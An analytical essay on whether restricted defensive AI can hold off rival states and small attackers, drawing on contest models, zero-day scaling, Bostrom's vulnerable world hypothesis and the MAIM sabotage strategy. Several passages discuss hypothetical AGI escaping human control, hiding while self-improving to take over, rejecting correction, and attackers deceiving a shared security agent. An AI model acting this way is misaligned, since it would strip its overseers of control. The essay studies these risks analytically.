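The break-even lead is 2 to 1 in every column. A steeper contest makes the view more plausible, because it brings the small attacker's chances closer to zero and lowers the restricted defender's chances at parity. When luck counts for more, the handicap hurts the defender less against a rival power, but its lead also protects it less against small attackers. A defender that loses 4% of contests despite a lead of 1,000 to 1 is still in danger if there are thousands of attackers, or if it cannot survive one defeat.

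*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) examines the most extreme case, in which the stronger side always wins. Under that rule, a defender otherwise equal to its rival would lose if it had any handicap. But the paper also cites an old belief among military strategists that defense usually takes fewer resources than attack. If each unit of defense is worth three units of attack, a defender with the same resources as its rival but half the effectiveness has 1.5 times the rival's strength and wins 60% of simple contests. The pessimism about rival powers therefore depends on defense having no large natural advantage, which may be true of some kinds of conflict and false of others.

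The share *s* may not stay fixed, either. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose investment in AI strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is absent when the defender has no AI, and it grows as the defender invests more. A rival power has the resources to study and wear down a state's defensive systems in this way. A small attacker might do some of this with few resources, for instance by testing attacks against a copy of the same model.

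### Why growing budgets can favor attack first and defense later

The simple contest treats a fight between budgets of $1 and $10 the same as one between $1 billion and $10 billion. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the total amount matters too. They criticized an earlier definition under which an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense must need $6 million to overcome $2 million. But a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because invaders can walk around the half wall.

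Their model of a ground invasion shows the effect. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker masses its troops at as few points as possible. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, and defenders have the advantage in local battles. For example, a front might have ten points, with the attacker needing to outnumber the defenders at a point by more than 2 to 1 to break through. If one unit is the largest force that fits at a point, then 0.8 units get through when each side has one unit, and 1.2 get through when each side has two. When each side has five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot outnumber it by more than 2 to 1.

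Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. When budgets are small, the defender leaves gaps that an attacker can find and exploit. As budgets grow, the defender eventually covers nearly everything, and few gaps remain. Both stages depend on there being a limited number of places to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drone swarms might follow the same pattern but missile defense probably would not.

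They found the pattern again in the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, and that the attacker and defender each find flaws at random, in proportion to effort *A* and *D*. As long as neither has found them all, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

flaws that the defender has missed. When both sides invest little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps nearly everything it discovers. When both invest a lot, the defender has found most of the flaws and the attacker's discoveries are mostly useless.

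This model can represent a handicap by having a half-effective defender find flaws at half the usual rate. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort. An unrestricted searcher finds one flaw per unit of effort on average.

| Effort by each side | Zero-days if the defender is unrestricted | Zero-days if the defender is half as effective |
|---|---|---|
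| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

An unrestricted defender begins to gain ground once each side's effort passes 50. A restricted defender begins only at 100, and by then its rival holds twice as many zero-days as it would ever have held against the unrestricted defender. If AI is pushing both sides' efforts upward, restrictions could keep a state in the dangerous middle of this process for longer. This is a stronger reason to fear a rival power than the simple contest gives, because the same handicap now gives the rival 50 extra flaws instead of half a flaw.

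The model is also less reassuring about small attackers than the simple contest is. If a system has a million flaws and the defender makes 1,000 units of effort to the attacker's one, the defender finds only a thousandth of the flaws, so the attacker has a 99.9% chance of keeping its single discovery. In this model, a lead protects the defender only if the defender's effort is large compared with the number of flaws.

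That conclusion depends on the two sides finding flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that highly optimized search tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, which would favor the defender. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, the defender would only need to find as many as the attacker. A half-effective defender could do that with a lead of 2 to 1, as in the simple contest. Small attackers who download the same models that defenders use may be fairly close to this situation, though defenders would have to be allowed to search as thoroughly.

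Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was uncertain. In the long run, they expected it to favor defense if tools became good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also assumed that a flaw is no longer a danger once the defender has found it, which is true only if somebody fixes it.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think the argument fails for most companies because, although heavy investment can favor defense, many organizations do not make it. They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Companies often increase their security spending only after a successful attack. A national resource lead does not help a small manufacturer if its attacker only has to outmatch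 the part-time contractor who maintains its computers.

This objection affects the claim about small attackers more than the claim about rivals. The objection has little to do with restrictions, since a company that doesn't install updates would be exposed even with unrestricted AI. Governments and large technology companies can use some of their lead for everyone's benefit by fixing widely used software before release. Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and SQLite's developers fixed it before release. Murphy and Stone point out that firms often run enough software of their own to need their own defenses as well.

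### When resources cannot replace a forbidden action

In all these models, a restriction makes the defender less effective at everything, so the defender can compensate by doing more. Some restrictions work like that. If approval steps halve the number of alerts a team can handle in a day, a government can hire a second team and more people to give approvals.

Other restrictions rule out a whole kind of action. Suppose that protecting a hospital takes two steps, finding an intruder and removing the intruder from the network. A defender that does both at half speed can catch up by doubling its budget. If its AI finds intruders at full speed but may never remove one, its average effectiveness is the same, but no budget will help, because every added copy of the model will also refuse to disconnect a machine. In the contest, *s* is zero for that step, so its product with any lead is also zero.

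When the hosted models' filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators, buying more of the same service would not have helped, but the investigators could switch to another model or do the work by hand. A small attacker is therefore dangerous when the defense requires an action that the defender's AI is not allowed to take, no other tool can take, and people cannot take fast enough. Defenders with large resources have more ways to fill such a gap, as long as they know about it before the attack.

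In some fields even unrestricted AI might not help. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a highly capable protein-structure prediction model, which might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The paper adds that a lead in model quality disappears as a field approaches a performance ceiling. If the best model is barely better than a freely available one, safety depends mainly on whether the capability favors attack or defense. A defender can still have more copies of the model and staff, but those may be of little use if the necessary countermeasure does not exist.

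### Evidence for and against

Spending figures are a poor test of whether attack or defense has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attack, like defense, can be expensive and that estimates of its cost vary widely, though some people have taken high defensive spending as a sign that attack has the advantage. The offense-defense balance can also mean several different things, including how much damage attacks do and how hard they are to carry out.

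A better test would pit attackers using an unrestricted open-weight model against defenders using restricted AI, with the defenders' budget equal to the attackers', 10 times as large and 100 times as large. Repeating each round without the restrictions would directly measure how much they hinder the defenders. The results would support the view if removing the restrictions made little difference when the defenders had 100 times the budget but a large difference when the budgets were equal. If attackers with a hundredth of the budget often won even against unrestricted defenders, the lead would offer less protection than the view requires. If the restrictions made no difference when the budgets were equal, there would be less reason to think that defending against a rival power requires anything other than restricted AI.

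Researchers should also record why the defenders lost each exercise. A resource lead can prevent defeats that become rarer as the defenders add staff and computing power. If the defenders kept losing at the same step whatever their budget, that would suggest a restriction has ruled out something necessary. Researchers could also check how often defenders had already found the flaws that attackers used, since a high overlap would make a lead more valuable.

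Outside exercises, the most useful comparison is between the victims of small attackers. If well-funded organizations that install updates promptly suffered serious breaches about as often as careless ones, that would count against the view. If losses at well-run organizations held steady while open-weight models improved, that would support it, unless the attackers had simply moved to easier targets. Any such result would need repeating, because AI may be shrinking the resource lead.

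The claim about rival powers is much harder to check from outside. Intelligence agencies hide their successes, and a state may not learn for years that a rival has been inside its networks. A period with no known attacks could mean that restricted AI is holding the rival off, that the rival has chosen not to attack, or that nobody has noticed an attack. Governments would probably learn more about this claim from exercises in which both sides have equal budgets than from their own incident records.

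## The view that one small attacker can be enough

Some people argue that one small attacker can be enough when a single defeat would be a catastrophe, even though a large resource lead lets a defender win nearly every contest with such attackers. Some of them add that responsible defenders would leave much of their lead unused.

### Why good AI might fail to stop bad AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He thought that in many scenarios powerful good AGI would fail to stop AGI that had escaped human control.

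One premise of this view is that destruction may be easier than protection. A person with a match can burn down a house that took a year to build, and the fire brigade has to reach the right house in time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models include cases where heavy investment favors the defender, so the premise does not hold everywhere. It may hold in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. The view requires the premise to hold in only one field where an attack could be catastrophic.

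Byrnes's next premise is that people may not trust good AGI enough to let it act. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he distinguishes "helper AIs", which do what a human supervisor wants, from autonomous AIs, which do what they think best. He is very pessimistic about whether people with helper AIs could defend themselves against a ruthless, power-seeking AGI. He thinks autonomous AIs would have a better chance because they could invent technology and copy and improve themselves without waiting for anyone.

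Restricted AI is close to what Byrnes means by a helper, and he describes a mistake its supporters can easily make. People picture close human supervision when asked whether helpers are safe, but superhuman speed and experience when asked whether helpers can compete. An AI that waits for approval at every step cannot also respond in milliseconds. But removing the supervision is risky. Byrnes expects that autonomous AIs of roughly human ability would take the future out of human hands within years, which is the kind of outcome restrictions are meant to prevent.

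Byrnes also counted limited resources among the defenders' problems. Even a rich country may spend little on defense until something has gone wrong.

The remaining premise is that responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) explains how the law adds to this reluctance. Parts of the post were written with AI, and it offers reasoning instead of data, but the legal point is sound. The owner of an obedient AI is liable for what it does, so they must keep it within the law. An attacker's AI can break into servers and run on them, or hire people with stolen money. A private security company can clean its clients' machines but usually has no right to touch anyone else's, and the police can generally act only in their own territory. But a lawful defender may have public trust and the authorities'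 cooperation.

Courts and legislatures can widen what defenders may do. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States without first asking the owners. But the operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws that the hackers had used, and a faster attack could have done its damage by then.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thought only extreme measures could work: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGI that does not accept correction, or building an enormous defense system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He considered all of them unlikely. A year later, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he was still pessimistic but stressed that the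 matter was very uncertain and that reasonable people could disagree.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is among those who disagree, arguing that good people will use powerful good AI to stop bad people from making powerful bad AI. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes replies that this plan fails if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is reliably good. Restricted AI partly avoids that problem, but LeCun's argument then depends on whether the restricted AI is still powerful enough to stop the bad people.

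### Whether the most ruthless owner grows fastest

Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. He assumed that alignment goes well, so that AGI reliably obeys its owner, and that nobody uses the first AGI to stop other people from building more. He argued that the number of owners would then keep growing until one ordered an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over.

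This argument depends mainly on the attacker's ability to hide. Herd imagined machines that build more machines in remote places, underground or even far from Earth, so that the attacker's resources double again and again before anyone notices. Responsible owners would hesitate to turn the landscape over to military production or to upend existing governments, so the most ruthless owner would grow first. Herd compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others. In his version, the players meet only once and their number keeps rising.

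A commenter replied that both sides can grow fast, so fast growth need not change their relative strength. Suppose the defender starts with 1,000 times the attacker's resources. If both double their resources every year, the lead remains 1,000 to 1. If the attacker doubles every six months and the defender every year, the attacker catches up in about ten years. If the defender does not grow, the attacker needs about ten doublings to catch up. Herd's conclusion therefore depends on how much more slowly the defender grows, and on whether the attacker can stay hidden long enough to catch up.

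Restrictions could slow that growth. An AI that needs approval for each purchase will expand more slowly than one that steals what it needs. But a defender can approve a large factory once and does not have to build it in secret. The attacker's operations would also become harder to hide as they grew. Herd himself said the truth was unknown.

Another objection is that two of Herd's assumptions are in tension. If whoever attacks first wins, the first responsible owner of AGI should be able to stop everyone else, and ruthless owners would never get the chance to attack. One answer is that such an attempt might work but be so bloody that responsible people would keep putting it off. Herd hoped that governments would agree to halt the spread of AGI once they understood the danger. He thought that a handful of governments with AGI might survive for a while, but that a growing number of owners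 would not.

### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrated the concern about small attackers with an example that does not depend on AI. He imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could try to suppress the discovery, but other scientists would eventually make it too. Governments could also ban glass and seize batteries, but some people would have hidden a supply. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would destroy many cities. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom considers this a matter of luck.

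Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

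The easier an attack is to carry out, the less damage each one has to do to devastate civilization. Bostrom considers a bomb with a yield of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Such a bomb would make terrorist groups more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that killed billions after one release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. If almost anyone could make a bomb that destroys one city, no single person could devastate civilization, but hundreds of separate bombers might.

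Bostrom treats destruction by states as a separate problem. In his "safe first strike" scenario, only large states have nuclear weapons, but new technology lets them track missile submarines and destroy an enemy's whole arsenal before it can respond. Each side then has a reason to attack, if only because it fears that the other will. The danger comes from these incentives, which would move even a normal government. If only one in a million actors with this capability would attack, a handful of nuclear states would not be very alarming. Easy nukes are dangerous even though normal people have no reason to attack, because so many people could.

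Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident his hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), before Bostrom's article appeared in a journal. He doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance as the remedy.

### The arithmetic of many attackers

The earlier calculation for 200 amateur hackers also applies to *n* people who each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe for two values of *p*, which are illustrations and not estimates of real danger.

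| People able to try | One year, *p* = 1 in 100,000 | Ten years, *p* = 1 in 100,000 | One year, *p* = 1 in 1 million | Ten years, *p* = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% |

With *p* at 1 in 100,000, a defender facing 100,000 people is more likely than not to suffer a catastrophe within the year. A larger lead lowers *p*, but the total risk also depends on *n*. If ten times as many people gain the ability to attack, the defender has to cut *p* to a tenth to keep the total risk the same.

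Restrictions on the defender can also matter much more when there are many attackers. In the simple contest with one attacker, halving the effectiveness of a defender with a very large lead only doubles a tiny chance of defeat. But when 10,000 people are each a separate threat, doubling each person's chance of success raises the yearly risk that at least one succeeds from 9.5% to 18%.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used similar reasoning to estimate how long civilizations survive once many of their members can destroy them. Even with optimistic assumptions about people's behavior, his model gave human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the method to about 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles involving genetic techniques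 between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If 2,755 people or organizations each posed the same risk, it would be 251 years.

Publishing papers on genetics is weak evidence that someone could make such a plague, and the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. If the calculation for 180,000 people had been correct at the end of 2015, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of surviving until late 2026. Its survival suggests that the number of capable people, or the danger from each, was lower than assumed. The calculation is more useful for showing how sensitive the risk is to the number of people than for predicting a date.

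All these calculations assume that each attacker succeeds or fails independently of the others. But attackers may read the same instructions, use the same open-weight model and face the same border checks, and one well-publicized attack may inspire others.

The risk can be much lower when all attackers face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a workable method exists. If it does, each of 100,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it successfully in a year, and otherwise nobody can succeed. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if their chances were independent. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the method exists, because a catastrophe within the year is almost certain if it does, and the world can be safe indefinitely if it does not. Whether the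 view is right may therefore depend less on the number of attackers than on which technologies turn out to be possible.

### How many would try, and how many would fail

One reply is that very few people want to kill millions. The probability *p* is a person's yearly chance of trying multiplied by the chance that the attempt works, so a value of 1 in 100,000 could mean that 1 person in 1,000 tries each year and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. If only 1 person in a million tried, with the same success rate, the yearly risk from 100,000 capable people would fall from 63% to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the true proportion, so this reply could be enough on its own or could fail badly.

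Bostrom argues that almost any action, however self-defeating, will appeal to somebody in a large enough population. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. With AGI, the person who causes the destruction might not want it. In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Byrnes lists people who might build an AI that relentlessly pursues a goal. They might do it to win a war, make money, impress other researchers or see what happens, and some would trust a safeguard that doesn't work. The number of people who want mass destruction, Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", may be small, but the number who are careless or overconfident is probably much larger.

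Plots also fail because they have many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an attacker who has found a flaw in a computer system usually still has to take several actions to complete the attack, and defenders might detect any of them. If a plot has ten steps and the attacker has an even chance of completing each, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Small improvements in the attacker's chances can quickly weaken this protection. If better tools raised the chance at each step to 80%, about one plot in nine would succeed. Small improvements in detection help defenders in the same way, so long as they can act on what they detect before the next step.

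The most promising reply is that a defense can lower every attacker's chance at once. A vaccine protects people no matter who releases the disease, and a software patch blocks everyone who would have used the flaw. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) predicts that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers, partly because even small businesses and charities could afford AI agents that install patches and watch for intruders around the clock. The second pair of columns in the table shows the effect a shared defense might have, with each person's chance cut to a tenth of what it was.

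These measures mostly suit restricted AI, since an agent can screen orders or install approved patches without much freedom. But many organizations might not use them, as Murphy and Stone found with ordinary security updates. A shared defense can also fail everywhere at once. If thousands of companies relied on the same AI agent, an attacker who learned to deceive it might get into all of them.

Several layers of defense can reduce that risk. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. However, otto.barten and Martin point out that layers in one field offer no protection if the attacker can win in another. A country might guard its computer networks well and still suffer a catastrophe from a disease, so it is only as safe as its defense in the weakest field where a single defeat would be catastrophic. They conclude that the overall balance between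 attack and defense remains uncertain.

### What would have to exist

The view holds only if some technology lets a small group cause a catastrophe in one attempt, or lets many groups cause one through separate attacks. The group must be able to obtain the materials, learn the skills and finish before anyone stops it. Defenders must also have no affordable way to limit the damage afterwards. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), AI in November 2025 did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation, but this might reflect only the technology of the time.

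In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a few ordinary people could follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today but thinks that people will probably discover some eventually, and that superhuman AI would speed this up. His candidates include easily made nuclear or antimatter bombs, self-replicating machines, pathogens far deadlier than COVID-19, and hacks that take over power grids, banks and nuclear weapons at the same time. Ordinary cybercrime does not qualify, because owners can restore websites that an attack like Mirai takes offline.

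Nielsen adds that whether a set of instructions is ruinous may depend on the world in which it is used. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and a new missile is less dangerous if a working shield already exists. Developing defenses early can therefore keep a technology from meeting the conditions. He also allows for "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what defenses people had prepared. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible, and he finds an easily made self-replicating machine more plausible.

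Removing the restrictions on a defender's AI would do little against a dominant recipe once someone had used it. The defender would have to keep people from discovering the recipe, obtaining the materials or carrying out the attack. Bostrom argues that full protection against technologies of this kind would require constant worldwide surveillance. That depends more on what people allow their governments to do than on how freely an AI may act. Restrictions on AI matter most when a defense exists but has to work faster than people can approve it, as when a defender must disconnect thousands of infected machines within minutes. A defender could prepare for some of these cases by authorizing specific emergency actions in advance.

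## The view that rival powers can be deterred and small attackers cannot

A defender can also prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. On this view, a rival power is less dangerous than its strength alone would make it, because it has territory, leaders and an economy that an opponent can threaten. A criminal nobody can find has much less to lose, and a terrorist who expects to die has almost nothing.

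Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that powerful states can deter each other in several ways but that nobody can robustly deter non-state groups. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said that biological weapons would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. He called chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atom bombs" and expected the great powers to cooperate in keeping them from spreading, since rogue actors could use them to threaten any state's survival. The Soviet Union is a large exception to his claim about superpowers, because it joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them.

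### When a threat works

Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G* from an attack. Let *p* be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *r* the chance that the victim then retaliates, and *C* what the retaliation would cost the attacker. The threat deters the attack when

*p* × *r* × *C* > *G*.

All four are the attacker's own estimates, so a sincere threat has no effect if the attacker does not believe it. The table applies the condition to three attackers, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

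| Attacker | Chance of identification | Chance of retaliation | Cost of retaliation | Expected cost | Expected gain | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State planning a destructive attack | 80% | 50% | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | Yes |
| Criminal group whose host country rarely makes arrests | 30% | 5% | 500 | 7.5 | 20 | No |
| Terrorist ready to die | 95% | 90% | 5 | 4.3 | 100 | No |

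The state has so much to lose that the threat of retaliation would still deter it if the victim had only a 25% chance of identifying it. Better identification alone would do little to deter the criminal group, because the victim would have to identify it more than 80% of the time. Police cooperation would help more. If the host country arrested identified members half the time, the group's expected loss would rise to 75. The terrorist would lose only 5 even if retaliation were certain.

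Real criminals do seem to respond to such threats. Several Russian-speaking ransomware groups wrote their software to shut down if it found a Russian language setting on a victim's computer, presumably to avoid giving the Russian police a reason to act. A terrorist group's leaders may want money, territory or a foreign sponsor's protection, all of which an opponent can threaten, even if its recruits are willing to die. Punishment has less effect on the careless AI developers who worried Byrnes, because they do not expect to cause a catastrophe and so have little reason to consider the penalty for causing one.

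### Punishment and likely failure

Defenders can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives the example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Its example of deterrence by punishment is threatening sanctions that would leave the invader worse off even if it won. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, though it may not deter a determined attacker unless failure is nearly certain.

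In the condition above, denial reduces *G*. If success is worth *V* to the attacker and the attack succeeds with probability *s*, the expected gain is *s* × *V*. Cutting the terrorist's chance of success by a factor of 50 would reduce the expected gain from 100 to 2, which is less than the 4.3 the terrorist expects to lose. The terrorist might then give up or look for a softer target.

Restricted AI is well suited to denial, because jobs such as patching software and watching networks do not require knowing who the attacker is. Punishment hardly depends on AI, since a government can impose sanctions or launch missiles whether or not its AI is allowed to write exploits. Restrictions that would make a government lose a conflict with an equally strong rival might therefore barely weaken the threat that deters the rival from starting one.

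Rival powers can be deterred only as long as the defender can still retaliate. In the podcast, Hendrycks described AI that might locate nuclear submarines at sea, or design a missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A rival with either capability would have much less reason to fear retaliation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a state considering a first strike has a probability *π* of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can reply. If *D* is the damage it suffers when the strike fails and *I* is the up-front cost, striking becomes worthwhile only when victory is worth more than

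(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

With invented values of *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, victory must be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of working, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. A state that doubts its strike would work can wait and survive. The paper argues that waiting is not safe in a race to AGI, because the follower can no longer retaliate if the leader succeeds, and both suffer if the leader loses control of its AI. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner would dominate the loser completely.

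### Threatening the project before it succeeds

If retaliation might come too late, a state could threaten to stop the rival's project in advance. Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

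On this view, states would fear a rival's pursuit of superintelligence because a state with sole control of it might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that approached superintelligence, and would carry out the threat if it failed to deter. Expecting this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance. The most important activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation builds the next.

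Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of steps that gives the other side a chance to back down before each new one. A state might begin by covertly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It could then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks wants data centers to have their own remote power plants, so that an attacker could disable a data center without cutting off a city's electricity. The strategy also includes inspections, so that states don't have to rely entirely on spies, and talks about red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage.

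MAIM requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks doubted in the podcast that American companies could make themselves secure against a superpower without years of work and a loss of competitiveness, and he thought trying would be destabilizing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists not pursuing SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM. A company could still aim for SL3 or SL4 to keep out criminals and terrorists. But a rival able to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it. One defender of MAIM counted such theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states.

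This strategy appeals to restricted defenders because they need not match a rival's most dangerous AI if they can stop the rival from building it. People can plan sabotage, and missiles work without a frontier model. But a defender whose AI is barred from offensive operations could find the covert steps on the escalation ladder harder, and might resort to the violent ones sooner.

### Hidden progress

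MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that they could in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with far less hardware than American companies used for comparable models. Senior US officials said it had surprised them.

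Arnold described two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and order unwarranted sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and act too late. Fear of the second mistake could push a state into the first, since each side would know that the other was tempted to strike early. More spying might not help, because an intrusion used to measure a rival's progress can also be used to steal it. When he wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, some at several sites.

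In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that states that cannot see each other's projects would be afraid with or without MAIM, which at least proposes inspections and regular communication. They also think sabotage is practical, because frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground.

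The reply's account of where the fear comes from is fair, but it doesn't explain how inspections would begin. MIRI found that the proposal is circular. A state is supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a red line, but without inspections it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed one. The state might have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

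### Unclear red lines

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event that radar can detect. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that the United States had gone too far. A state could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that no single one would justify an attack.

MIRI objects to drawing the line at fully automated AI research, which might seem clear enough, because that point comes very late and leaves little time to notice the change and act. An earlier line would overlap with ordinary commercial work, since a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from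 a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not require exact red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. If talks fail to establish what a state will tolerate, the state can communicate it through a limited act of sabotage.

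That last remedy seems risky between nuclear powers, though the general point about ambiguity is sound. The lack of attacks on the power grid is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because it may be that no rival has wanted to attack the grid yet.

### Escalation, and sabotage that only delays

China would also have to believe that it could sabotage an American project without starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might reasonably prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja credit this same ambiguous threat with protecting the power grid, but it could also deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

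*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles as a deterrent. The paper considers relying on this threat dangerously unstable.

Sabotage might not achieve enough even if it did not escalate. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and that both projects continued more slowly. There were few exercises, and the players' choices may differ from those of real governments. Governments may be willing to accept a delay for a chance at world dominance.

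Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. It has little more to lose by defying the threat, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A defiant state would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and might choose less provocative methods. If it kept going anyway, it would reveal its intentions, and other states could consider harsher measures. This response probably answers the objection, but it relies on the threat of wider punishment, which is the part of the strategy most likely to start a war.

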